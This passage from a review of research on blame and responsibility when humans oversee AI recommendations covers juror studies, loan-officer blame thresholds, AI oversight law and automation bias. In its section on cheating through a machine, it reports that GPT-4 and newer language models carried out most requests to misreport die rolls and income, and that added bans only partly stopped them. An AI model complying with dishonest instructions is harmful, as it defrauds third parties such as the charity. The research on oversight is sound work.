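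The German physicians were more lenient overall. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the physicians, like the American public, took both standard care and the AI system's advice into account, but only the AI system's advice had a statistically reliable effect on the physicians' ratings. They rated a physician who accepted the unusual dose as highly as one who accepted the standard dose. With 248 physicians, the study could have missed a modest effect of standard care, but it found no sign that medical experts judge colleagues more harshly for following unusual AI advice.

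Both experiments are hard to interpret because the treatment always harmed the patient. A physician who accepted the advice had therefore followed a bad recommendation, while one who rejected it had ignored a good one. Participants may have objected more to rejecting advice that turned out to be right than to contradicting a machine. Neither experiment included a version in which a human colleague gave the advice. In Leib and colleagues' punishment experiment, advice had much the same effect whether it came from a person or from GPT-4, so physicians may get the same protection from agreeing with any respected source as from agreeing with an AI system.

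### Radiologists and the abnormality the AI caught

Tobia and colleagues did not include a physician working without AI, so they could not tell whether having an AI system raises or lowers a professional's risk overall. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues (2025) included a radiologist working without AI in their randomized study. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the study's two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist misses bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist misses an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delays treatment and leads to the patient's death.

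More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of five versions of the case. In one version, the radiologist had no AI system. In two, the radiologist had an AI system that also missed the abnormality, and in the other two, the system caught it. One version in each pair disclosed how often the system made mistakes.

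According to AZmed, a company that makes AI for radiology, 72.9% of jurors found against the radiologist when the AI system had caught the brain bleed that the radiologist missed. Jurors were more lenient when the system had missed it too, but Code & Cure, a podcast on medical AI, reports that this gave the radiologist little protection. Bernstein told the university that missing something an AI system has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without an AI system.

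So when a radiologist has missed something, the AI system can hurt their case in court a lot but help it only a little. The experiment measured only what happens after a miss, though. A good system also prevents some misses, and a patient whose disease is found in time has no reason to sue over a missed diagnosis, so the results don't show that radiologists are legally safer without AI.

Disclosing the system's error rates made jurors less severe towards radiologists who had disagreed with it, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports. An invented example shows why these rates matter. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI system flags 9 of those along with 9 healthy scans:

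share of flags that are false alarms = 9 / (9 + 9) = 50%

share of cleared scans that contain a bleed = 1 / 982 = about 0.1%

A radiologist who dismisses one of these flags has an even chance of being right. A juror who doesn't know this may assume the machine is nearly always correct and that only a careless doctor would ignore it. Bernstein's explanation in AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, is that people overestimate how accurate AI is, so contradicting it looks worse than it should. The second figure could help a radiologist who agreed with the system, since trusting a result that is wrong about once in a thousand cases seems reasonable.

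In March 2026 the same team published a follow-up in *Nature Health* with 282 participants. In the case they judged, an AI system flags a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly disagrees. This time the researchers varied whether the radiologist had read the scan once or twice. Nearly 75% of participants found against the radiologist after one reading and 53% after two, according to *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026). If the two groups were about equal in size, this 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points.

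The second reading showed that the radiologist had taken more care, though the mistake and the harm stayed the same. This again fits the path model. It also suggests that observers mind a person's disagreement with an AI system much less when they can see the work that person did.

### The incentive to agree

Someone who reviews an AI system's advice can be blamed for wrongly accepting or rejecting it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, a clinician who follows wrong advice may be liable for misdiagnosis, and one who rejects correct advice may be liable for disregarding available information. The review cites a September 2026 article by the ethicist Daniel Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

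The two risks cancel out only if both mistakes attract the same blame. Let q be the probability, in the reviewer's own opinion, that the AI system is wrong about this case. Let A be the blame for approving advice that turns out to be wrong, and R the blame for rejecting advice that turns out to be right. Then:

expected blame for approving = q × A

expected blame for rejecting = (1 − q) × R

A reviewer who cares only about blame should reject the advice when the first figure is larger than the second, which happens when

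q > R / (A + R)

If A and R are equal, the threshold is 50%. That is also the best threshold for the patient if both mistakes do equal harm. If rejecting good advice attracts more blame than approving bad advice, the threshold rises, and the reviewer will sometimes approve a recommendation they think is probably wrong.

The physician experiments allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Their ratings run up to 7, so 7 minus the rating can serve as a proxy for blame. For the American participants in 2020, accepting bad advice to give the standard dose scores 1.23 (7 − 5.77), and rejecting good advice to give it scores 3.13 (7 − 3.87). The threshold is therefore 3.13 / (1.23 + 3.13), or 72%.

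| Who is judging | AI recommends the standard dose | AI recommends the unusual dose |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 72% | 56% |
| American adults, 2023 | 59% | 52% |
| German adults, 2023 | 56% | 48% |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 64% | 57% |

These percentages depend on treating the rating scale as a measure of blame, so only the general pattern deserves weight. In seven of the eight cells, physicians draw less blame for approving the AI system's recommendation than for rejecting it, and the difference is larger when the system recommends what physicians normally do. The difference is smaller in the more recent American data, and larger among German physicians, who advise German courts, than among the German public.

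Reviewers have an incentive to agree with an AI system because they are blamed less than if they disagree and are wrong, but they can still be blamed when they agree. In the hospital experiments, observers judged a nurse who authorized the AI system's decision very differently from one who had no control over it. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants assigned a bank employee more responsibility when the employee's teammate was an AI system.

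None of these experiments measured reviewers' actual decisions, so they show that the incentive exists but not that people act on it. Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that physicians calculate their liability case by case, and expect liability to influence them through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, point out that liability can distort decisions in either direction. Physicians are more likely to rely on AI, even when its advice is counterintuitive, if the law shields them when they use it. If the law punishes every departure from standard practice, they will reject counterintuitive advice even when it is correct.

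### When one mistake is easier to discover

The calculation so far assumes that both mistakes are discovered, but in lending, wrong refusals often aren't. The bank finds out about a wrong approval when the borrower defaults, while an applicant who was wrongly refused may never learn that they qualified.

Suppose that observers would blame the officer equally for either mistake, but that the bank discovers every default and only one wrongful refusal in ten. When the AI system recommends refusal, agreeing with it risks a mistake that will probably stay hidden, and rejecting its advice risks a visible one. Each kind of blame has to be multiplied by its chance of discovery:

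threshold for rejecting advice to refuse = 1 / (0.1 + 1) = about 91%

threshold for rejecting advice to lend = 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) = about 9%

An officer who wants to avoid blame will therefore sign a recommended refusal unless they are at least 91% sure that it is wrong, but will turn down a recommended loan if they think there is a 9% chance that it is wrong. Wanting to avoid blame makes the officer more likely to follow the AI system in the first case and less likely in the second, because they are trying to avoid the mistake that someone will notice.

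The 91% threshold also affects how carefully the officer checks. If reading a file seldom leaves anyone that sure the system is wrong, it will seldom change the decision, so an officer with a long queue has little reason to open the file and will sign without reviewing it. If the bank audited enough refusals to discover half of the wrongful ones, the threshold for rejecting a recommended refusal would fall to 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 67%, and officers would have more reason to read the files.

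Making careful disagreement less risky would also weaken the incentive. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians record a reason for accepting or rejecting an AI system's advice, other than the fact that the system gave it. The second reading in Bernstein and colleagues' follow-up could work similarly. Suppose half of jurors would find against a radiologist who had agreed with an AI system's mistake. The threshold for disagreeing would then be 75 / (50 + 75), or 60%, after one reading and 53 / (50 + 53), or about 51%, after two, which would almost remove the incentive.

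This works only if the second reading gives more protection to radiologists who disagree with the AI system than to those who agree with it. According to AJMC, nobody yet knows whether it would reduce liability when both the radiologist and the AI system miss the abnormality. If it reduced liability by the same proportion for both groups, the threshold would go back to 60%, because agreeing would be as attractive as before.

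## Whether people feel and act less responsible when an AI stands between them and the harm

Most of the experiments so far measured what observers think of the loan officer. The officer's own sense of responsibility also matters, because an officer who feels little responsibility for a refusal has less reason to read the file. Researchers studied this sense of responsibility in people who act through other people long before they studied it in people who act through machines.

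### Milgram's helpers

Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience*, an article taken from a 1974 book, describes a series of experiments at Yale. As the "teacher", a participant reads word pairs to a "learner". The experimenter tells the teacher to give the learner an electric shock for every mistake, starting at 15 volts and rising to 450. The learner is an actor who receives no shocks but demands to be let out at 150 volts and screams at 285. Whenever the teacher hesitates, the experimenter says to go on.

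In the first experiment, 25 of 40 participants went all the way to 450 volts. When another 40 participants could choose the level, the average was below 60 volts and only two went above 150. The orders therefore mattered far more than any wish to hurt someone.

In one variation, the participant only read out the word test while another person gave the shocks. Of 40 participants, 37 carried on to the end. They excused themselves by saying that the man who pulled the switch was responsible. The table compares this with three other versions. Its figure for the version with the learner in the same room comes from Scientific American.

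| What the participant did | Share who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Read the test while someone else gave the shocks | 93% |
| Gave the shocks, with the learner in another room | 63% |
| Gave the shocks, with the learner in the same room | 40% |
| Gave the shocks and forced the learner's hand onto the plate | 30% |

Fewer people obeyed the closer they came to the harm, but the versions also differ in other ways, such as the personal force added in the last one. Participants who only read the test aloud may also have thought that quitting would make no difference, because somebody else was giving the shocks.

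Milgram argued that people who obey come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for what they do. One participant, whom he calls Fred Prozi, objected after 180 volts and asked who would take responsibility if anything happened to the learner. The experimenter said he would, and Prozi continued to 450 volts. Another, Gretchen Brandt, said at 210 volts that she didn't want to be responsible, and stopped. These cases fit the explanation, though participants who blamed the man operating the switch might have been looking for an excuse afterwards.

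The helpers were subordinates, but an officer who instructs an AI system is in charge, more like the participants in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010). In three laboratory experiments, one player repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, often close to nothing. A player who hires an agent can keep one who shares little, without ever having to choose a selfish division in person.

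### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, grouped into four main studies, that tested whether people also behave worse when the agent is a machine.

The first two studies used a die-roll task. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

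In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple computer program do it. There were three ways to instruct the program.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
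| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports: accurate, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
| High-level goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated more when they could be vaguer about what the machine should do. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars, and someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to spell out the lie.

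The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest. Someone choosing at random would have had a 14% chance of picking it, and a participant who chose the middle may have considered that a reasonable compromise. But careless choices cannot explain the whole result. Between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release about the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. If they had chosen at random among the six dishonest settings, only a sixth would have done so. The main findings also held when the researchers analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

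The drop in honesty from 95% to 75% with explicit rules surprised the researchers. A rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6" is as blatant as lying in person, so vagueness can't explain the drop. Having a machine deliver the lie may in itself make cheating a little easier, or people may find it easier to plan a lie than to tell one while looking at the die.

In the second study, which had 801 participants, those offered a machine could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. Those who used the machine cheated about as much as before. About half of the participants used the machine whichever method it offered, although the researchers had expected the vaguer methods to attract more users. People apparently didn't seek out a vague method in order to cheat, but many took advantage of one when they had it.

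People who give vague instructions can also have a good idea of what will happen. When the researchers asked a separate group how the machine would behave after training on each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. This is a problem for observers who judge people less harshly for giving vague instructions, as Carro and Lagnado's participants did with Henry Brown. That leniency makes sense if he meant no harm, but in the die-roll task, the vaguest instructions were the ones people most often used to cheat.

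The experiments show how people acted, but not that they felt less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility and found no clear pattern in the answers. Zoe Rahwan said in the press release that AI creates "a convenient moral distance", but this is an interpretation of the cheating, not something the researchers measured.

People may feel less responsible without noticing it, and so not report it in a questionnaire. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) distinguishes the instinctive feeling of having caused something from the considered judgment that one caused it. People did not have the instinctive feeling about the results of commands they gave a computer. This matches earlier findings about people acting with other people, so the cause may be giving a command instead of acting oneself, whether a computer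 or a person receives it.

### Who carries out a dishonest instruction

Cheating through someone else requires their cooperation. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human and a language model to report die rolls for them. Based on what the writers said they had wanted, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same as with explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

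The human and AI agents differed in how often they followed the instructions. Another 975 people and the language model GPT-4 received the same instructions. The people could earn 5 cents for every roll they reported as the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. When the writer wanted every roll reported as a 6, 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4.

To check whether people had worded their requests to machines more bluntly, the researchers also gave the human agents the instructions meant for machines, and the machine those meant for humans, without telling the agents whom the instructions were for. The machine still complied much more often.

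The fourth study used a tax task instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. This makes cheating more serious, because it takes money from a charity. On average, the 695 participants in the final sample wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine to declare 82.9%. This time the difference was statistically reliable, but it was small, and independent readers of the instructions didn't notice it.

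Some participants wanted their agent to declare nothing at all. The table shows what the agents did with those requests.

| Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

Humans and machines were equally likely to ignore the request to cheat and declare the full income. The machines obeyed more often because many of the humans cheated only a little, which the machines rarely did. The tax results therefore show that people told to cheat often cheat less than asked, but not that they are more likely than machines to be completely honest.

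Köbis and colleagues then tried to make four language models refuse. They added a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair, a reminder that misreporting this result is dishonest, or a ban on misreporting it. They put the message either in the model's background instructions, which users don't see, or at the end of the user's request.

With no message, three of the models complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and the fourth complied with 79%. The most effective message was the ban, placed at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever message it received, but in the die-roll task the three newer models usually kept cheating with any other message or placement. The ban is also the hardest message to use widely, because somebody has to write one for each task and attach it to the request of a person who may want to cheat. All four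 models date from 2023 or 2024, so these percentages may not apply to current systems.

These findings suggest that machines can increase dishonesty in two separate ways. First, some ways of instructing a machine make people more willing to cheat. Second, even if people ask for the same amount of cheating as before, more of it happens when the agent doesn't refuse. For example, if an officer wants a qualified applicant turned away, a colleague might resist, but an AI system may not.

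People can also get the result they want by choosing the right agent instead of giving instructions. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants pick a human or machine agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Still, 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would rather do such a task themselves in future.

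### Handing over a hard choice

People can want to avoid a decision for reasons other than selfishness. Hüholt and Szech gave participants a moral choice in which they had nothing to gain. A $5 donation would buy one child a mosquito net, unless the participant switched to a $7 donation that would give seven children vitamin A. Either donation could save lives. The researchers actually made the donation for one participant in ten.

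Before choosing, participants could hand over the decision, in which case they would never learn the outcome. Some could hand it to an AI and others to another participant. Most decided for themselves, but more people delegated to an AI than to a human. In the first experiment, with 800 mostly student participants, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the human. In the second, with larger samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. People who found the choice very difficult delegated more than twice as often as those who found it very easy.

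The second experiment also varied whether the choice was real.

| Available delegate | Hypothetical choice | Real choice |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 20.7% delegated | 15.9% delegated |
| AI | 25.9% delegated | 29.7% delegated |

When a real donation depended on the choice, people became less willing to leave it to another person and more willing to leave it to an AI. The preference for the AI over the person rose from about 5 points with hypothetical donations to 14 with real ones, so a study using only hypothetical donations would have missed most of it.

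Hüholt and Szech think people use the AI to get rid of responsibility, and justify this by persuading themselves that it is capable. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the choice was real, compared with 2.63 when it was hypothetical. When the delegate was human, the rating was 2.47 in both cases. The AI was a program trained to imitate other participants' choices, but the participants rating it had no information about how it worked or how good it was.

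The effect on these beliefs is small, however, and even the highest average is below the middle of the scale. The reasons people gave in the first experiment also point in another direction. Of those who delegated to a human, 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19% of those who delegated to the AI. The most common reason for choosing the AI was that it would decide better. Hüholt and Szech read this as a more comfortable excuse, but some people may simply have meant it. (Only 27 people delegated to a human in that experiment, so the first of these percentages is rough.)

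In the second experiment, participants reported how responsible they wanted to be, how responsible they felt, and whether they felt they had a moral duty to decide. On a five-point scale combining these answers, people who delegated scored 0.76 points lower than those who decided for themselves. The difference was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI.

Most of the additional 0.24-point difference came from people who kept the decision. They felt more responsible when the alternative was an AI than when it was a human, scoring 0.16 points higher. Among people who delegated, those who gave the decision to an AI scored only 0.08 points lower (0.24 − 0.16) than those who gave it to a human. The additional difference therefore doesn't show that delegating to an AI relieves people of much more responsibility than delegating to a human.

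It's also unclear whether delegating makes people feel less responsible or people who already feel less responsible are quicker to delegate. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that their data don't show which is the case.

### Overseeing a drone

Faas and colleagues avoided that problem by controlling how much choice participants had. They randomly assigned 274 people to four groups, all of which watched videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each of ten videos, something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do.

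The screen always showed six actions. In one group, participants could select any of them. In the others, an AI system blocked the ones it classified as unsafe, which left four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action. In the first nine videos, the AI system never blocked the right action. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Participants then rated their own responsibility on a seven-point scale.

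People who could select only one action felt less responsible than each of the other groups. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about the situation. Having two actions instead of six made no measurable difference, but with about 70 people per group, the study could have missed a modest one. Only the single-action group made better decisions, which is unsurprising because their only option was the right one. They rejected it in about 3% of cases.

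Faas and colleagues conclude that people keep feeling responsible as long as they have a meaningful choice. But no participant had a meaningful choice about whether the drone crashed, because every action would have failed. All four groups therefore score 0 for responsibility on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Participants with two or more actions felt more responsible because they seemed to have a choice, and they may have wondered whether another button would have saved the drone.

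Before the crash, the participants with one action had also seen the AI system's remaining option work nearly every time, while the others had made more mistakes of their own. This might explain part of the difference in how responsible they felt. Every group had an AI system, so the study can't show whether having one makes overseers feel less responsible.

It's also unclear whether the relief came with more blame for the machine. The paper's summary reports that participants' views of the AI system's responsibility did not change, but its results include a difference in those views between the group with one action and the group with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ reliably.

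Participants with one action had much the same task as a loan officer who signs off recommendations, because they could accept or reject the AI system's proposal. But rejecting the last action did nothing to save the drone, whereas an officer who rejects a recommended refusal could get the applicant a loan. The officer might therefore feel as responsible as the participants with two actions, provided the bank lets officers overrule the system in practice.

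### Feeling relieved while others still blame

Observers do not always excuse the people who are most likely to feel relieved of responsibility. In Arnestad and colleagues' experiments, a manual mode increased the blame placed on the person even when it was unusable. An overseer with one button and a few seconds to act may feel that the machine made the decision, while an observer sees only that a person was in charge.

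Observers and delegators may also disagree about whether an AI or a human partner reduces a person's responsibility more. Leib and colleagues' observers held people slightly more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a human's, whether the advice was selfish or generous. Hüholt and Szech's participants rated themselves slightly less responsible after delegating to an AI than after delegating to a human. Both differences are small, and following advice isn't the same as delegating a decision, so these results are at most weak evidence of a disagreement.

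An overseer may also feel more responsible than an observer thinks they are. An observer who knows that every action would have crashed the drone might not blame the overseer at all, but some participants with six actions would still have felt responsible.

### Why people felt more responsible in the loan teams

Nyilasy and colleagues found that people took on more responsibility when they imagined processing loans with an AI system than with a colleague. This is puzzling if machines relieve people of responsibility, but the studies differ in several ways that could explain it.

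| Study | What the AI condition was compared with | What the person could still do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues, first two studies | Doing the task in person | Decide what the machine should do | More cheating, no clear change in feelings |
| Hüholt and Szech | A human delegate | Nothing after delegating | Delegation went with a larger drop in responsibility |
| Faas and colleagues | More choices with the same AI system | Accept or reject one action | Less felt responsibility |
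| Nyilasy and colleagues | A human colleague | Check or question the AI system | A larger share of responsibility |

The most plausible explanation is that feelings of responsibility depend on what the person could still do. An employee who shares a task with an AI system can imagine having checked its work, and may feel that nobody else would have. Someone who has handed over a donation decision can do nothing more, and a drone overseer with one action can do very little. On this account, an AI partner makes people feel more responsible while they still have a real part in the decision and less responsible once they don't. Hüholt and Szech's results fit both parts of this explanation, since the people who kept the decision felt more responsible when the alternative was an AI.

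Whether people chose to work with the AI could matter as well. Hüholt and Szech's participants chose whether to delegate, so those who did probably included many who wanted to avoid responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues assigned their participants an AI teammate. This difference can't explain the drone result, however, because Faas and colleagues also assigned people to their groups.

The studies also measured responsibility on different scales. Participants in the loan-team study used a slider to divide a fixed total, while the drone overseers rated themselves separately and could report feeling less responsible without assigning more responsibility to anyone else. Some of the apparent conflict may disappear if future studies use the same scale.

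Finally, the loan teams were imaginary. The donation experiment shows that real consequences can change how people treat an AI, and can have the opposite effect on how they treat a human. People who imagine working with an AI system may describe the conscientious employee they would like to be. They might be more willing to let the system decide if they had a real queue of files and could be blamed for the outcome.

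An experiment could test these explanations by having people review real loan files with either a colleague or an AI system. Some reviewers could change the decision, and others could only confirm it. After a mistake, reviewers would rate their own responsibility on a set of separate scales, and observers would rate them on the same scales. If the conflict depends mainly on whether people can change the decision, an AI partner should raise felt responsibility among reviewers who can and lower it among those who can't. Comparing the two sets of ratings would show whether observers also excuse the reviewers who feel less responsible.

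## Whether human sign-off can carry responsibility

When a bank has an officer sign every refusal that its AI system recommends, the signature may have up to four jobs:

- Preventing errors: the officer spots bad recommendations and rejects them.
- Making someone answerable: the applicant can ask a named person for reasons.
- Assigning legal liability: a court can tell who has to pay.
- Reassuring the public: people know that a human is in control.

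A signature can serve one of these purposes without serving another. An officer who signs off without ever opening a file prevents no errors, but the applicant still has someone to write to.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) quote the article's list of what an overseer must be able to do: understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself), interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, a bank that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority,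 and support them.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation. The law firm Cooley says the regulation came into force six days before that date. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include a bank's credit-scoring system, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

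The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already covers the loan case. Article 22 gives people a right to avoid decisions made solely by automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. One exception is a decision necessary for a contract, but the person can then demand human intervention and contest the result.

A signature is therefore valuable to the bank, because Article 22 doesn't cover decisions that a human really makes. But European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token gesture doesn't count. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

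In Colorado, a signature does not take a decision outside the law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers lending decisions from 1 January 2027 if a system's output materially influences them, and a recommendation can do that whoever signs. An applicant whom the bank refuses can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must:

- have the authority to change the decision
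- have training for the task
- consider the primary evidence
- know the system's main limitations, the kinds of input it uses and the principal factors behind its output
- not default to that output.

But the bank has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so it could argue that a proper review costs too much.

The same law requires courts to divide fault between the system's developer and its deployer, here the bank, according to their relative fault, but only in lawsuits over unlawful discrimination. The developer is liable only if the bank used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. In general, neither can use a contract to pass liability for its own conduct to the other, and using an automated system is no defence. The officer who signs is ordinarily neither a developer nor a deployer, so this rule assigns the officer no share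 of the fault.

Colorado's governor signed the law on 14 May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Applicants gain no new right to sue under it, so enforcement depends on the state's attorney general. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw says the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). Crenshaw complains that this promise isn't binding and wants businesses to have at least another year.

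### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that an overseer can do this only if four conditions hold. The table compares these conditions with the two laws, using the researchers' reading of Article 14 and applying the same scheme to Colorado's definition.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Article 14 | Colorado's human review |
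|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that would really change the outcome | Can override or stop the system | Has authority to change the decision |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation and of what each action would do | Understands the system's limits and output | Has training, the primary evidence and the main factors behind the output |
| Self-control | The attention and freedom to choose an action and carry it out | Can decide against the output and knows about automation bias | Does not default to the output |
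| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk | Little direct equivalent | No direct equivalent |

The first three conditions are also the ones that Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility. They sum up their view as a formula:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

If they are right, a signature can only record a moral responsibility that the signer already has because of what that person can do, know and control.

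Sterz and colleagues criticise Article 14 for covering a system's output but not its input. Colorado's definition fills this gap by requiring a reviewer to consider the primary evidence and know what kinds of input the system uses. Neither law sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload.

The four conditions come from a philosophical argument, not an experiment, and words such as "sufficient" are deliberately vague because different settings need different amounts of knowledge. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The two approaches could lead to different judgments of a well-trained, attentive officer who misses most errors because they are hard to see. Sterz and colleagues could reply that this officer didn't know enough, but then the bank can't be sure the conditions hold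 until it counts the errors.

### An officer with 20 seconds per case

Suppose the bank gives an officer 20 seconds for each recommended refusal, which comes to 1,440 cases in an eight-hour day. The officer can accept or reject a recommendation but cannot phone the applicant, ask for a payslip or put the file aside.

The officer has some causal power. The reject button works, so it isn't what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a control that only seems to make a difference. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give the signature the maximum score of 1, because the refusal depends on it. But rejecting a recommended refusal means lending money without having read the file. The officer can't hold a doubtful case until someone has checked it, which would be the sensible response.

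The officer lacks epistemic access. If a file takes five minutes to read properly, the officer has time to read only a fifteenth of it. The officer also sees the recommendation first, and Sterz and colleagues point out that people who have seen a system's prediction selectively notice information that agrees with it.

Self-control is doubtful because few people can stay attentive through 1,440 similar decisions. People also tend to become less careful when the system is usually right and nothing bad happens for a while, a tendency psychologists call learned carelessness.

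The bank partly determines whether the officer's intentions fit the role. The officer may want to catch mistakes, but if the bank judges its staff by how many files they finish, every careful check makes the officer's performance look worse.

On this account, the officer isn't morally responsible for a wrongful refusal that only a careful reading would have revealed. The manager who set the limit is a better candidate for responsibility, because the manager knew the caseload and could have changed it. The officer may still be responsible for other failures, such as signing for months without telling anyone that checking was impossible. Gaube and colleagues warn that arrangements like this give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. Observers may blame the officer anyway, as they blamed people whose manual controls were unusable.

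### Whether signatures prevent errors

The best-known case against human oversight is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), which examined 41 policies from around the world. Green argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it makes faulty systems look acceptable. Organisations often buy AI systems because they expect them to outperform their staff, then rely on the same staff to catch the systems' mistakes. Green would not require human oversight until there is evidence that people can do the job in question.

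Research on automation bias supports the first part of the argument. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82% and 46%.

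Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people and AI systems working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve on the better one's results when that was the human, and to worsen them when it was the AI. A signature is therefore most likely to prevent errors where the officer has information that the system lacks, such as why an applicant's income dropped for three months.

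Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described an extreme example of signing without reading in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. They reported that the health insurer's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, compared with the officer's 20 seconds. Software had flagged the claims by comparing diagnoses with treatments, a simpler method than most AI uses. Cigna disputed the report.

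People also approve most of what AI agents ask to do. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the permission requests they see. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them had apparently switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

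A high approval rate does not prove that people aren't checking. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A perfect officer rejects those 50 and approves 95%. A careless officer who rejects 50 at random also approves 95% but catches only two or three of the errors. To tell them apart, the bank has to know what share of the wrong recommendations each officer rejects. The 93% figure is worrying mainly because it could reflect either kind of approval. A review time of 1.2 seconds per claim is much stronger evidence that people aren't checking.

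There is also evidence that people catch errors in real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff in an American child welfare service who decided which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A fault had caused their software to show some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

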